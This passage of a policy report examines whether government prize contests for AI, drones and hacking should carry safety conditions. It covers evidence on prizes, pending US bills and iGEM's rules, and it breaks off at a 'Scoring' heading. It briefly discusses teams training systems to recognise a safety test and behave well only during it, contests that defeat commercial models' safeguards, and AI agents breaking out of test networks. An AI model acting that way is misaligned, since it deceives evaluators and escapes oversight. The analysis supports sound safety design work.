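A use condition written by the sponsor would avoid much of this problem because it would bind every entrant, including replacements for companies that left. For example, DIU could have required that drones attack only targets a person had approved, and could have tested this in every sprint that involved targets. Such a rule might have driven some companies away, but Anthropic had reportedly offered human oversight anyway, and DIU had more applicants than it accepted.

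### The outcome as of December 2026

If the contest kept to its six-month schedule, it ended around August 2026. As of early December, there was no clear public sign of a winner, of how much prize money DIU had paid or of a follow-on contract.

On November 20, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) that the Pentagon had announced work on software to let one operator control a mixed group of unmanned systems. The description fits Orchestrator but also fits other Pentagon swarm projects, so the report is weak evidence that the contest succeeded.

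Michael had promised that companies that performed well would "move immediately into follow‑on contracts." The Pentagon has promised less in at least one other prize challenge. NSIN, a Pentagon network for working with startups, said in answers to questions about Project G.I. that winners became eligible for further prototype agreements but were not guaranteed one.

Follow-on contracts could be worth far more to the companies than the prize. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027. That is more than 500 times the prize fund. A follow-on contract would also give the Pentagon another chance to limit what the drones may target and what they may do after losing their connection, since its announcement set no such limits.

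## Whether prizes speed up capabilities, and the case for and against conditions

How much a safety condition can achieve depends partly on how much the prize speeds up development. If a prize brings a dangerous capability forward by several years, its rules apply to the people who build that capability first, but if companies would have built it just as soon without the prize, the rules apply only to those who enter.

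Economists have more theory than evidence on whether prizes speed up capabilities. *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), a National Academies workshop summary, reports that most of the thousands of papers and textbooks on prize design are theoretical. Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than 100 prizes, found only a few studies that convincingly compare a prize with what would have happened without it. Those few point to positive effects, though Challenge Works has a reason to be optimistic about prizes because it runs them.

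### A century of farm machinery

The most careful measurement of prizes' effects comes from agriculture. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839 to 1939 and offered money and medals for better machines. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas listed the 15,032 inventions that competed and the 1,986 awards, then matched them against more than 900,000 British patents.

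The society announced its prizes a year ahead, so inventors had time to respond. Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into 12 categories and checked whether a category attracted more entries and patents in years when the society offered more for it. They adjusted for events that affected every category in the same year and for each category's long-term trend.

This comparison could still mislead if the society picked categories that were already improving quickly. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle: soil machinery, then harvesting machinery, then machines for preparing crops and animal feed. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same cycle without the prizes, so a rise in a category's patents in its prize years is much better evidence that the prizes caused it.

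Over the full century, one more medal in a category was associated with 12 percent more entries, and doubling the cash was associated with 7 percent more. The prizes had no clear effect on the number of patents over the century. In the rotation years, an extra medal raised patents by about 8 percent, while doubling the cash raised them by less than 1 percent. An extra medal raised the number of patents that owners later paid to renew, a rough sign of value, by 18 percent, though that estimate became less certain once Brunt and colleagues accounted for cash prizes.

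The prizes therefore probably produced some additional invention but no surge, and prestige seems to have mattered more than money. On average, the cash was only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, but winners could advertise the society's approval to buyers. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered, perhaps because they could see from the list of prizes which machines people wanted. DARPA's 2016 contest influenced Chinese officials in much the same way.

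Some of the extra patents may reflect effort that inventors moved from elsewhere. In their 2011 draft, Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors switched into the prize categories, and concluded that switching could not explain the rise. In the published version (2012), they wrote more cautiously that switching explained part of the rise. They also acknowledged in the draft that some inventors might have held back their work until a prize year, in which case the prize would appear to have caused inventions that it had delayed.

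Prizes may matter less when an invention is worth a lot of money. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan studied several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850. Inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and didn't seek the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, which gave these inventors one reason not to apply.

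### Evidence from modern contests

In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues studied a $10 million contest for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on a gallon of gasoline or the equivalent in other energy. They observed events, interviewed people and surveyed the teams. The 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the prize money, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Winning was not an important motive for many entrants.

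Murray and colleagues compared the contest with what economists and policymakers expected of prizes. They did not compare it with what would have happened without the contest, so they give no estimate of how much sooner efficient cars arrived because of it. We can't estimate this from the private spending either, because some of that money might have gone into similar cars anyway.

Kay (2011), whose work Challenge Works summarizes, studied two spaceflight contests. The $10 million Ansari X Prize drew more than $100 million in spending and sped up work already under way. A $2 million NASA-sponsored contest for rockets that could take off and land vertically drew about $20 million and started work in a narrow field where nobody had been active.

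The spending figures for DARPA's vehicle races are less reliable. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a literature review by researchers at Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate that entrants spent 50 times the prize, but the researchers had not checked it. If the estimate refers to the $1 million offered in 2004, it implies about $470,000 for each of the 106 applicants. In *Eyes on the Prize*, Tweney reports that Sebastian Thrun put the cost of Stanford's winning entry in 2005 at about $500,000. The estimate is probably too high, because most applicants in 2004 never reached the starting line and can hardly have spent nearly as much as Stanford did.

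Rethink Priorities describes a better comparison by Sigurdson (2021), which covered more than 1,600 researchers, some who took part in DARPA's 2005 race and similar ones who did not. Over the next ten years, participants' number of different coauthors per year rose by 31 percent relative to the others. Participants were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. This supports the view that the races spread knowledge through people, but it does not show when driverless cars would have arrived without the races.

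Even awards for past work can draw people into a field. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), also in the Rethink Priorities review, examined 405 scientific prizes and found that in the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40 percent more publications and 37 percent more newcomers than similar topics. The effect may differ for contests that set a goal in advance. But it suggests that a sponsor can move researchers simply by drawing attention to a topic, so even a small prize may not be harmless.

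### The contests compared

The rotation at the farm shows offers a better comparison than any of the AI and cyber contests. For those contests, the next best evidence is what people could do beforehand, who else was paying for the work, and what happened afterwards.

| Contest | State of the art before | Rival funding | Time to practical use | Who copied or reused the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
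| DARPA vehicle races | Test cars that could steer themselves on highways | Limited: universities, carmakers, military research | 11 years from the last race to paid rides, almost 13 to driverless rides for the public | Google and startups, mainly by hiring entrants |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Analysis tools that experts ran by hand | Limited: universities and security companies | A few years, to a commercial testing product | Chinese contest organizers; researchers who used the published code and data |
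| Robot Hacking Games | DARPA's finalists; expert Chinese hackers | State bodies, universities and companies | Unknown | No confirmed case |
| Tianfu Cup | Experts who had already won at Pwn2Own | State hacking programs and security companies | Under two months for the iPhone exploit | Hackers who spied on Uyghurs |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Commercial language models; free automated testing | Very large: AI companies | Under a year | Mostly the original teams; the code is open to anyone |
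| AIMO Prize | Google DeepMind's systems one point below gold at the IMO in the year of the first win | Very large: AI companies | No clear use outside research | Other entrants; Nvidia in later models |
| Drone swarm prize | Small swarms with simple maneuvers | Very large: the Pentagon's drone budget | Unknown | No public evidence |

The vehicle races are the most plausible case of a prize speeding up a capability. Few companies were investing in driverless cars in 2004, and most of the teams that applied the next year were new to the contest.

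The Cyber Grand Challenge probably brought forward complete machines that could both attack and repair, though they used existing techniques. Ordinary government purchasing then funded much of the work of putting the winner, Mayhem, into use. CSET reports a later $8 million contract to take Mayhem into production and a $45 million contract to deploy it across Pentagon networks. Together these were worth more than 26 times the first prize.

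The AI Cyber Challenge and the AIMO Prize mostly benefited from AI progress that was already under way. In both fields, general-purpose models that companies had built for their own reasons could soon do much of what the specially built entries did. The contests more plausibly advanced work that companies had less reason to fund, such as checking software patches and fitting strong mathematical systems onto a single chip.

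The Tianfu Cup did little to advance the state of the art, since its entrants were already experts, but it probably changed who had their exploits. The drone swarm prize is too recent to judge, though the Pentagon's other spending on drones makes it less likely that the prize will greatly speed up development.

Prizes therefore seem to have changed the timing of advances most where few others were paying for the work, and Kay's two spaceflight contests fit this pattern. The evidence comes from only a handful of cases, and the older contests have had more time to show results.

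The time between a contest and practical use has also fallen, from more than a decade for cars to less than a year for software repair. One reason is that software needs no factory or road permit. California began issuing permits for road tests about seven years after the Urban Challenge. A sponsor of a software contest can't expect regulators to add missing protections before people start using the results.

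### How a contest can crowd out safety

A contest can also lead entrants to neglect work they would otherwise have done. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the general problem as a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. In one example, a school can easily test basic skills but has no good test for curiosity or creative thinking. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, the teacher has a reason to shift time from curiosity and creative thinking to the tested skills.

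In the model, the worker divides effort between the tasks, and effort on one can make effort on the other more costly. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. If the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay, the best bonus for the measured task is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same value for the unmeasured task. The worker gives up d units of effort on the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one.

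Suppose an extra hour of work on capability is worth 10 to a sponsor, an hour of safety work is worth 12, and each extra hour on capability displaces half an hour on safety. The best bonus for an hour of capability work is then 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4, well below the 10 it seems to be worth. If each hour displaced a full hour of safety work, the best bonus would be −2, and the sponsor would do better to offer no bonus for capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder might rush and neglect details that are harder to put in a contract.

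A contest differs from this model because it pays a few winners and gives everyone else nothing. That probably makes entrants focus more on whatever the judges measure, and it may also make them bolder. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) randomly assigned entrants in a software contest to compete either for a single $15,000 prize or for the same amount split among several winners. Entries competing for the single prize were more novel. A sponsor that wants caution as well as novelty may prefer to divide the money.

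A safety test can change how a team divides its time. Suppose a team has 100 hours to prepare and cares only about winning. If the judges score only capability, safety work adds nothing to the score, so the team spends all 100 hours on capability. The sponsor then adds a pass-or-fail safety test that takes 20 hours of safety work to pass. The team can't win if it fails, so it now spends 80 hours on capability and 20 on safety. It has no reason to spend a 21st hour on safety, because a better result on the test earns nothing.

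If the test is easy to game, the team can teach its system in five hours to recognize the test and behave well only during it.

| Rule | Hours on capability | Hours on real safety | Hours on gaming the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges score only capability | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound safety test | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Safety test that is easy to game | 95 | 0 | 5 |

The weak test does not make the system any safer, but the system's pass could mislead buyers.

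Inspections can deter the team from gaming the test. Gaming it frees 15 hours for capability work, raising the total from 80 to 95. If the team's chance of winning is proportional to those hours, that chance rises by about 19 percent. Gaming the test then lowers the team's chance of winning only if judges catch and disqualify more than about 16 percent (1 − 80/95) of the teams that try it. But when the leading teams are close, 15 extra hours may raise the chance of winning by much more than 19 percent, so judges would have to catch more of the cheating.

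Some people cheat on tests like these. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state exam. A test can also fail when nobody cheats, as the merging test did before the MIT–Cornell collision.

Real teams rarely spend nothing on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some unrewarded work because they enjoy it, and engineers usually don't want to hurt anyone. Safety work can also help a team win. A driverless car that hits a wall is both dangerous and unlikely to win, so a race rewards some safety work automatically. This overlap is much smaller for a program that writes attacks, which can score well whether or not its owner controls who can use it. The crowding out of safety work is therefore a bigger worry in the hacking contests than it was in the desert races.

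Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when employers can't measure a task well, they often restrict what workers may do instead of adjusting their pay. Containment conditions are restrictions of this kind. For example, an isolated network keeps attack code away from the public without anyone having to score how safe the code is.

When workers neglect a task, employers can also give it to someone else. DARPA did this for its first vehicle race by supplying the stop system, so teams did not have to choose between building a reliable radio link and making the car faster.

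### The arguments for conditions

Few people have argued directly about safety conditions on AI prizes. Most of the relevant arguments come from work on prizes, contracts or new technology in general.

Sponsors have to write rules anyway, so they can add safety rules without waiting for a new law. Bershteyn and VanRoekel's advice on insurance is based on the same idea. Murray's research suggests that writing good rules is hard. The car contest began with one class of vehicle and one race, and its organizers later had to create two divisions and add two more races. Murray told MIT News that such changes are almost inevitable but must respect the teams already taking part. A safety rule written at the start may miss the real danger, and adding one midway may look unfair. Sponsors therefore have good reason to say in advance how they will change the rules, but not to leave safety out of them.

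Winning public money also makes a system look officially approved. The farm shows are good evidence that such approval matters, since medals attracted inventors more strongly than cash did. A government that gives first place to an unsafe system may help its maker find customers and investors. A sponsor could add a disclaimer, as DARPA did for its vehicle inspections, but buyers may give more weight to the victory. A safety test poses a harder problem because it adds to the approval, so a weak test could do more harm than no test. This objection applies much less to rules on isolation or disclosure, which don't certify that the winning system is safe.

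Another argument is that early choices persist. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), arguing that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before companies and users depend on it. Sigurdson's results offer some indirect support, because they link a single race to changes in how researchers worked together over the following decade. But those results concern collaboration, and nobody has shown that safety habits from a contest last as long.

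Collingridge also gave the best reply, which is that when a technology is new, people don't yet know which harms to prevent. When DARPA wrote its early rules for driverless cars, for example, it could not have told Uber's engineers to plan for a person pushing a bicycle across a road. Driverless cars developed slowly enough for regulators to learn from experience and add rules later. Regulators are less likely to have that time with software that people can use within months, so the argument from early choices is probably the strongest one for conditions on current AI contests.

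### The arguments against conditions

Conditions can drive entrants away. CSET's analysts list low barriers to entry among the main benefits of prizes because they bring in a broader range of people. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), as summarized by Challenge Works, studied 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors reduced the average entrant's performance, apparently because each had a smaller chance of winning, but made an outstanding entry more likely. On problems that required knowledge from several fields, the second effect was larger, so a rule that kept people out would have hurt the result.

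Boudreau and colleagues found that more entrants made the outcome worse on simpler problems. The economist Curtis Taylor had argued in 1995 that sponsors should limit entry, because teams duplicate one another's work when there are too many of them. Sponsors of dangerous contests already limit entry, as DARPA did with its qualifying rounds.

How much a condition costs teams also depends on whether the sponsor pays for it. A sponsor that provides the test network or the stop switch can keep the contest open to small teams. This is worth some expense, because even a losing team can contribute useful technology, as Team DAD did with its laser sensor.

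Another objection is that prizes are too small to give a sponsor much influence. Federal prizes are very small compared with federal research spending, and the leading AI companies now spend heavily themselves. Khan's history supports this objection because it shows that inventors with something valuable to sell mostly bypassed prizes. A large AI company could also skip a prize if it disliked a safety rule.

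However, the prize money is only part of what a sponsor offers. Entrants in the car contest wanted publicity and new markets, and a follow-on contract can be worth many times the prize. Rethink Priorities guesses that a typical large prize attracts two to ten times its value in private money. If a prize is too small to persuade teams to work on safety, it is probably also too small to persuade them to do much else they weren't already planning, which weakens the case for holding the contest.

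People in government often worry about rivals who ignore the rules. Emil Michael, who helped launch the drone swarm prize, wanted to remove AI companies' limits on military use, and Cary responded to China's hacking contests by suggesting larger American ones. Both were concerned about falling behind, though neither was arguing against safety conditions on prizes in particular.

The concern about rivals is more serious when a condition takes away more capability. The air gap at the Cyber Grand Challenge was expensive but made the machines no weaker. A rule that a person must approve every target reduces capability much more, because it could stop a drone from attacking when an enemy jams its radio, which is when the military most wants it to act alone. A sponsor might still accept that loss to protect civilians. In hacking contests, the concern about rivals can be a reason to impose conditions,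 because rivals can use whatever entrants publish.

Poor measures of safety are the most serious problem for scoring conditions. *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, by Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, starts from the difficulty of specifying all the technical features of a breakthrough in advance. Safety is often one of the features that sponsors can't specify. Capability is easier to test. DARPA found that vehicles' performance in the 2005 qualifying rounds was a good predictor of their performance in the race. Serious accidents are rare, so it would be much harder to check whether a qualifying test predicts them.

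Sponsors can respond by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and having people inspect the winning systems. These steps make gaming harder, but they don't help a sponsor measure a danger that nobody has thought of. Where safety is hard to measure, a containment condition or a release term is usually better, because judges can check whether a team obeyed it. For example, judges can check whether a computer has a network connection much more easily than whether the program on it is safe.

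### Choosing a protective goal

A sponsor can also reduce risk by choosing what to reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used the term "differential technological development" for the general idea of trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, discuss how a technology can reduce risk by making another technology safer, defending against its misuse or replacing it with something less dangerous. The order in which technologies arrive matters, even if all of them arrive eventually.

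CSET has recommended more federal contests on AI safety and security, cybersecurity, and making AI systems' decisions easier to understand and trust. A few small contests of this kind already exist. In one, a Pentagon contest with $350,000 in prizes, one winner built a chatbot that poses as a victim and keeps hackers talking so that defenders can learn their methods (CSET). Criminals would have little use for such a tool, though they might learn to recognize it by studying it.

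A protective goal avoids much of the crowding out. If judges score protection itself, a team that spends all 100 hours trying to win is spending them on safety. The measure still has to be good, or the team will spend those hours producing something that only looks protective.

The evidence on prizes also partly supports using them for protective technology. Rethink Priorities found two common rules of thumb. The first is that prizes suit problems where the goal is clear but the method isn't, and the second is that they suit fields where companies have too little reason to invest. Protective technology often fits the second rule, because the people it protects may never pay for it. It fits the first less well, because a contest can reward a program that blocks a known attack, but it isn't obvious when a goal like "trustworthy AI" has been met.

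Dual-use technology is the main difficulty, because a contest can speed up both a protection and the threat it is meant to counter, as DARPA's cyber contests may have done.

Suppose attackers would get a new hacking tool in 2030 and defenders would get a defense against it in 2033, leaving three years of exposure. A prize that brings the defense forward to 2031 cuts the exposure to one year. But if the same contest also helps attackers get their tool in 2028, the exposure is back to three years and starts two years sooner. The sponsor has to estimate both changes before it chooses the prize's goal, and the research on prizes is of little help.

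Even a contest with a protective goal may need conditions. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, needed coordinated disclosure for the real flaws its entrants found.

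## What current programs require and how future rules could be written

Since late 2025, the White House has ordered more AI prizes and members of Congress have proposed others. Some would pay for safety research, but the two most ambitious texts do not require sponsors to check whether a contest on another subject could cause harm. The general prize law still allows agencies to add their own safety conditions, and they can learn from a student biology competition that has screened risky projects for years.

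### The AI Grand Challenges Act

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) would have a year to set up a program of AI prizes. The director could choose challenges from 16 categories. The list begins with national security and cybersecurity and ends with problems with AI itself, including safety, privacy, robustness and explaining what systems do. Only a contest on cancer is mandatory, so the program might never hold one on safety. Each winner would get at least $1 million, or at least $10 million in the cancer contest.

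The director would write the rules for testing, judging and verifying entries. The rules could include any kind of safety condition, but the director would have no duty to include one. Before choosing a challenge, the director would have to consult the White House science office and ask for public comments. The director would also have to publish the targets and the methods for checking entries. None of these steps includes assessing what a challenge might speed up or spread.

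The reporting rules have the same gap. Within 60 days of an award, the director would have to describe the winning entry and "its benefits to the United States" to Congress. If the winner were a program that attacks software, the director would have to explain how it helps the country but not who else could use it.

Companies could help pay for the contests. The director could not consider their support when picking winners, but the ban does not cover picking challenges, where a donor's influence could matter more. Another section would have the White House science office coordinate the publication of data sets for grand challenges. It makes no exception for data that could help someone build a weapon, although classification rules would still apply.

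The one-page summary *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, from Sen. Cory Booker's office, describes prizes as proven tools for accelerating research. The evidence from farm shows and spaceflight contests is too weak to call them proven, but anyone who accepts the claim has good reason to ask what else the prizes would accelerate.

The bill has made little progress. Booker and two other senators introduced it on February 9, 2026, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the House version the same day. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes* noted that this was a second attempt. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, according to BillTrack50, and the House bill was still with the Science Committee in September, according to PolicySoup. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to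 reintroduce it and could add a risk assessment then.

### Two other approaches in Congress

In April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte also included AI prizes in a much broader House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act*. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan circulated a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would have the White House science office set up a prize program. Its first stated purpose is "expediting the development of artificial intelligence systems." The 14 suggested priorities include preventing malicious use of AI and understanding how models work, but the office could leave them out.

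The draft's most useful provision would require GAO, the congressional audit office, to study what people would have developed without the prizes, whether the prizes had "shortened the timeframe," and whether a grant or contract would have worked as well. Federal reporting now lacks this comparison. But the required topics include benefits and cost-effectiveness, not harm, so GAO could judge a contest a success even if it brought a dangerous capability forward by three years.

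Elsewhere, the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors to check them. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A small team below both thresholds could still win a federal prize with a dangerous specialized system.

Some prizes in the draft don't need safety rules. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would also create contests for measuring how well AI can automate jobs and for forecasting its effects on employment, neither of which seems likely to endanger anyone. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on oversight of advanced AI that they had developed as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

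The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create contests with safety as their goal. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced it in December 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would hold contests on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their outputs, and on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberate attacks. A summary by congress.wiki puts the funding at $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, about a third of the prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge. The first contests would start within 270 days of the bill becoming law. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup.

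Contests on robustness would need their own rules, because testing whether a model withstands attacks requires attacking it, and an attack that works on one commercial model may work on others. The bill targets widely used products, so a successful entrant could find a way to defeat the safeguards on a system that millions of people use. The sponsor would need coordinated disclosure, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, though a developer may need much longer to retrain a model than a maintainer needs to patch a program.

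The summary also warns that short deadlines and a focus on commercial products could favor large companies. This would be a particular problem here because the companies whose models are under attack would have the best access and a reason to prefer lenient tests.

### The prize clause in the Genesis Mission order

President Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is already in effect. It directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. One clause directs the president's science adviser to work with agencies to "launch coordinated funding opportunities or prize competitions" that draw companies into AI-driven research. The order's priority fields include biotechnology and nuclear energy. The prize clause requires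 only that agencies follow existing law and stay within available funding.

The order is stricter about access to the platform. The energy secretary must set up thorough vetting for outside users and make them follow rules on cybersecurity, classified information and exports. A team that won computing time on the platform would have to pass this vetting. It is less clear whether the requirement would apply to a team that only submitted a program and received prize money. Because vetting covers who the users are, a vetted team can still build something that others misuse.

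The annual report to the president must cover the platform's capabilities, the research results and any commercial products, but it does not have to cover accidents or misuse. CSET, which studied past contests as models for the Mission, recommended collecting feedback from participants and labeling each contest as a Genesis project on the government's contest website, both of which would help later researchers. Participants could easily be asked to report near misses and attempts to evade the rules as part of that feedback, though CSET did not propose this.

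Prizes have played a small part in the Mission's public funding so far. In February 2026, the department published a list of 26 science and technology challenges, which are research problems rather than contests. The following month, it offered $293 million for work on them through a request for applications (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), so it would choose teams based on their plans.

The missing conditions matter most in biology. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025), Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI point out that the government launched the Mission after withdrawing its oversight policy for dual-use biological research and before it had finished replacing it. They also ask who would oversee a private scientist who combines a federal AI model with experiments in an independent laboratory. A prize would invite that kind of work, since entrants use their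 own facilities and the sponsor may know little about them. A sponsor of a biology contest should therefore write its own rules rather than rely on existing federal policy.

A provision in the defense law for fiscal year 2026, quoted by CSET, is a little better. It calls for weighing the "benefits and costs" of a grand challenge to make biotechnology easier to engineer predictably. "Costs" could include risks to the public, but it could also mean only money.

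### Rules in recent American contests

The Department of Homeland Security opened a contest in September 2026 for programs that detect biological threats in genetic data from the environment. *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) reports total prizes of up to $999,990 and an entry deadline of October 14. The total is $10 below the level at which the general prize law requires approval from the agency head or a delegate. Camden doesn't explain the figure, but it shows how easily a sponsor can stay below a threshold based on money.

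The contest has three stages: a written proposal, a prototype, and a final test on data whose answers the entrants don't know, which makes it hard to tune a program to the test. Programs must also provide explanations and confidence levels with their results, so that emergency workers can decide what to do next. These requirements matter for safety because a false alarm could cause an evacuation and a missed threat could lead to deaths.

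Detection is meant to protect people, but an attacker could also use a good detector to test altered genetic sequences until one escaped notice. Publishing the detector openly would therefore be riskier than open publication was in the AI Cyber Challenge, where it suited the aim of helping volunteer maintainers. Hospitals and public health laboratories could instead use the detector through a controlled service without getting a copy.

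DARPA's *Surgical* competition offers $3.5 million for robots that can help with operations on badly injured people and eventually perform them alone. Applications closed on October 30, 2026, and the scored event will run from March 20 to 26, 2027. DARPA's overview lists three skill areas: working beside a surgeon, doing critical tasks independently and learning new tasks from a few examples.

The second area will be difficult to score safely. If judges reward independence alone, a robot that stops and asks for help will lose to one that carries on with a bad cut. Judges could instead give credit for stopping when the robot meets something it can't handle, and deduct points for needless stops. Teams could share their failures at the workshop scheduled for January and at the technical review after the awards. The Food and Drug Administration would also have to approve a surgical robot before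 anyone could sell it for use on American patients.

DARPA's Triage Challenge, in which drones and ground robots help medics find and assess casualties, has more specific public rules. In June 2026 revisions, DARPA (2026) added venue-dependent insurance requirements for drones and a waiver for flights beyond the operator's sight. Drones heavier than 300 grams need propeller guards to enter a building. The remote stop on a ground robot should halt its movement without cutting its power, much like the normal stop mode in the 2004 vehicle race. These are good containment conditions because an inspector can check each one before a run.

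### European and British prizes

The European Union's Large AI Grand Challenge gave four startups a total of €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time in 2024. The winners had to release their models under an open license for noncommercial use or publish their research findings. This choice lets a team keep a risky model private and still share what it learned, though publishing the method could carry some of the same risk.

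European sponsors can also rely on the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on companies, including prize winners, that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the market. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, when contests take place.

Britain has no comparable general AI law. Its Manchester Prize offers £1 million a year for AI that benefits the public, so the government influences risk mainly through its choice of subject. Data protection law and industry-specific rules still apply to entrants. The contest's own terms would have to cover any hazard those laws don't, such as a model that helps people evade a safety system.

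### Lessons from iGEM

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) is a yearly contest in which student teams engineer living things, usually microbes. It is run by a nonprofit and mostly awards medals, but the contest has faced the same problem as government prize challenges. Hundreds of teams work in their own laboratories and may build something dangerous before a judge sees it.

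iGEM publishes a list of organisms and biological parts that teams may use without asking. A team that wants to use anything else must describe the work and its precautions to iGEM's safety reviewers, who decide case by case, and must wait for approval before starting. No team may release an engineered organism outside the laboratory, even if the project is meant for use in a field or a river. iGEM can disqualify teams that break these rules.

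The list means little extra work for most teams, since a common laboratory strain needs no special permission, and reviewers can concentrate on unusual projects. The ban on release is simple enough for students to follow without judging how risky their organism is.

iGEM's rules have changed as students thought of new projects. In 2016 a team took up gene drives, genetic changes that can spread through a wild population much faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. The existing rules didn't address gene drives directly, and iGEM afterwards required special permission for work on them. A list of approved organisms can miss a hazard that comes from what a team does with them. Holding the contest every year helps because it gives the organizers regular chances to correct their rules.

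Most published accounts of the safety program come from people who helped run it. These accounts are good evidence of how the program works but weaker evidence that it prevented accidents, because many teams would have followed their university's safety rules anyway. The program also depends on students and supervisors reporting their plans honestly.

An AI sponsor could copy the structure more easily than the list. Much of a microbe's danger can be judged from its species, but the same language model can summarize court records or search for software flaws, so an AI list would have to describe activities. For example, a sponsor could approve work on synthetic data in advance and require review before any entry attacks software that people use.

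### Setting the goal

The sponsor first has to decide what to reward. If NSF held a contest in the Grand Challenges Act's cybersecurity category, it could pay for flaws found, for patches that pass a test, or for patches that maintainers accept and release within 60 days. The last option rewards the protection the public wants and gives teams a reason to write patches maintainers will trust.

It would also slow judging and make part of the result depend on volunteers who never agreed to take part, though the sponsor could pay them for their time. Teams would probably choose projects with quick, friendly maintainers and avoid neglected software, where an unpatched flaw may be more dangerous. Teams would also still build tools that find flaws, because they need those tools to know what to repair.

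Prizes seem to matter most where few others are paying for the work. This makes neglected protective technologies good subjects for a prize, but it also means sponsors should be most careful with neglected dangerous technologies.

### A risk review before launch

Before announcing a contest, the sponsor could have people outside the office that runs it answer four questions in writing:

- What could a person who wants to do harm achieve with a winning entry, or with a losing one?
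- When would someone else probably build it without the prize?
- Who would have to prepare, and how long would they need?
- What discovery during the contest would lead the sponsor to change the rules or stop?

Whether a contest needs this review should depend on how hazardous it is, not on the size of the prize. A sponsor could adapt iGEM's approach by listing the kinds of contest that need no review, such as employment forecasting, and sending all others to the reviewers.

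The review would take a few weeks and some experts' time, which is little compared with the year NSF would have to set up its program. Its forecasts would often be wrong, and the reviewers may feel pressure to approve a contest that the agency's leaders have already promised. Publishing a summary would make a careless review embarrassing, though for some subjects the sponsor would have to leave out details that could help an attacker. The reviewers should repeat the review before each phase, because AI models can become much stronger during a two-year contest.

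Congress could require such a review by adding a few lines. It could have the Grand Challenges Act require that the consultation on topics and the report on each winner cover foreseeable harms. It could also have the GAO studies in the June draft examine whether the earlier arrival of an advance had increased any risk.

### Entry rules

Every entrant should accept the safety conditions at registration, including those that apply after the contest. This agreement is the sponsor's main way to make losing teams follow the conditions, and the ruling on the Federal Trade Commission's phone-call contest gives some basis for treating it as a contract.

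For a contest with a serious risk of misuse, the sponsor could also verify who is on each team, who funds it and where it will work. It could adapt the vetting that the Genesis order requires for users of the federal platform. The general law's citizenship rule is a poor substitute, because a foreign intelligence agency would care more about the sponsor's test data than about the prize.

Vetting takes time and would deter some students, foreign researchers and independent hackers, who may have the most original ideas. Sponsors can reduce this problem by vetting only the teams that reach a stage with sensitive material. A determined adversary could still enter through a company with a clean record, or recruit a team member after the checks. Withholding any material that would be very dangerous if leaked is a stronger protection than vetting.

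### The test environment

The sponsor should normally supply the safety equipment, as DARPA did with the stop system for its first vehicle race. It can then be sure that every entry obeys the same signal. For software, the equivalent is an isolated network with logs that the entrants cannot alter.

This is expensive, as DARPA found in 2005. Isolation can also rule out useful entries, such as the AI Cyber Challenge systems that depended on commercial language models. A sponsor can then allow connections to a short list of approved services, record all traffic and cut the connection if a system tries to reach anything else.

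An AI agent whose task is to find weaknesses may find one in the test network. The Cyber Grand Challenge's organizers prepared for attacks on the contest's own infrastructure, and sponsors of contests with much more capable agents should do the same. Before the contest begins, they should hire people to try to break out of the test network and decide who may stop the event. The other likely failure is that containment applies only during the event. Unless the rules also cover preparation, teams may spend two years testing the same systems on ordinary office computers.

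### Scoring

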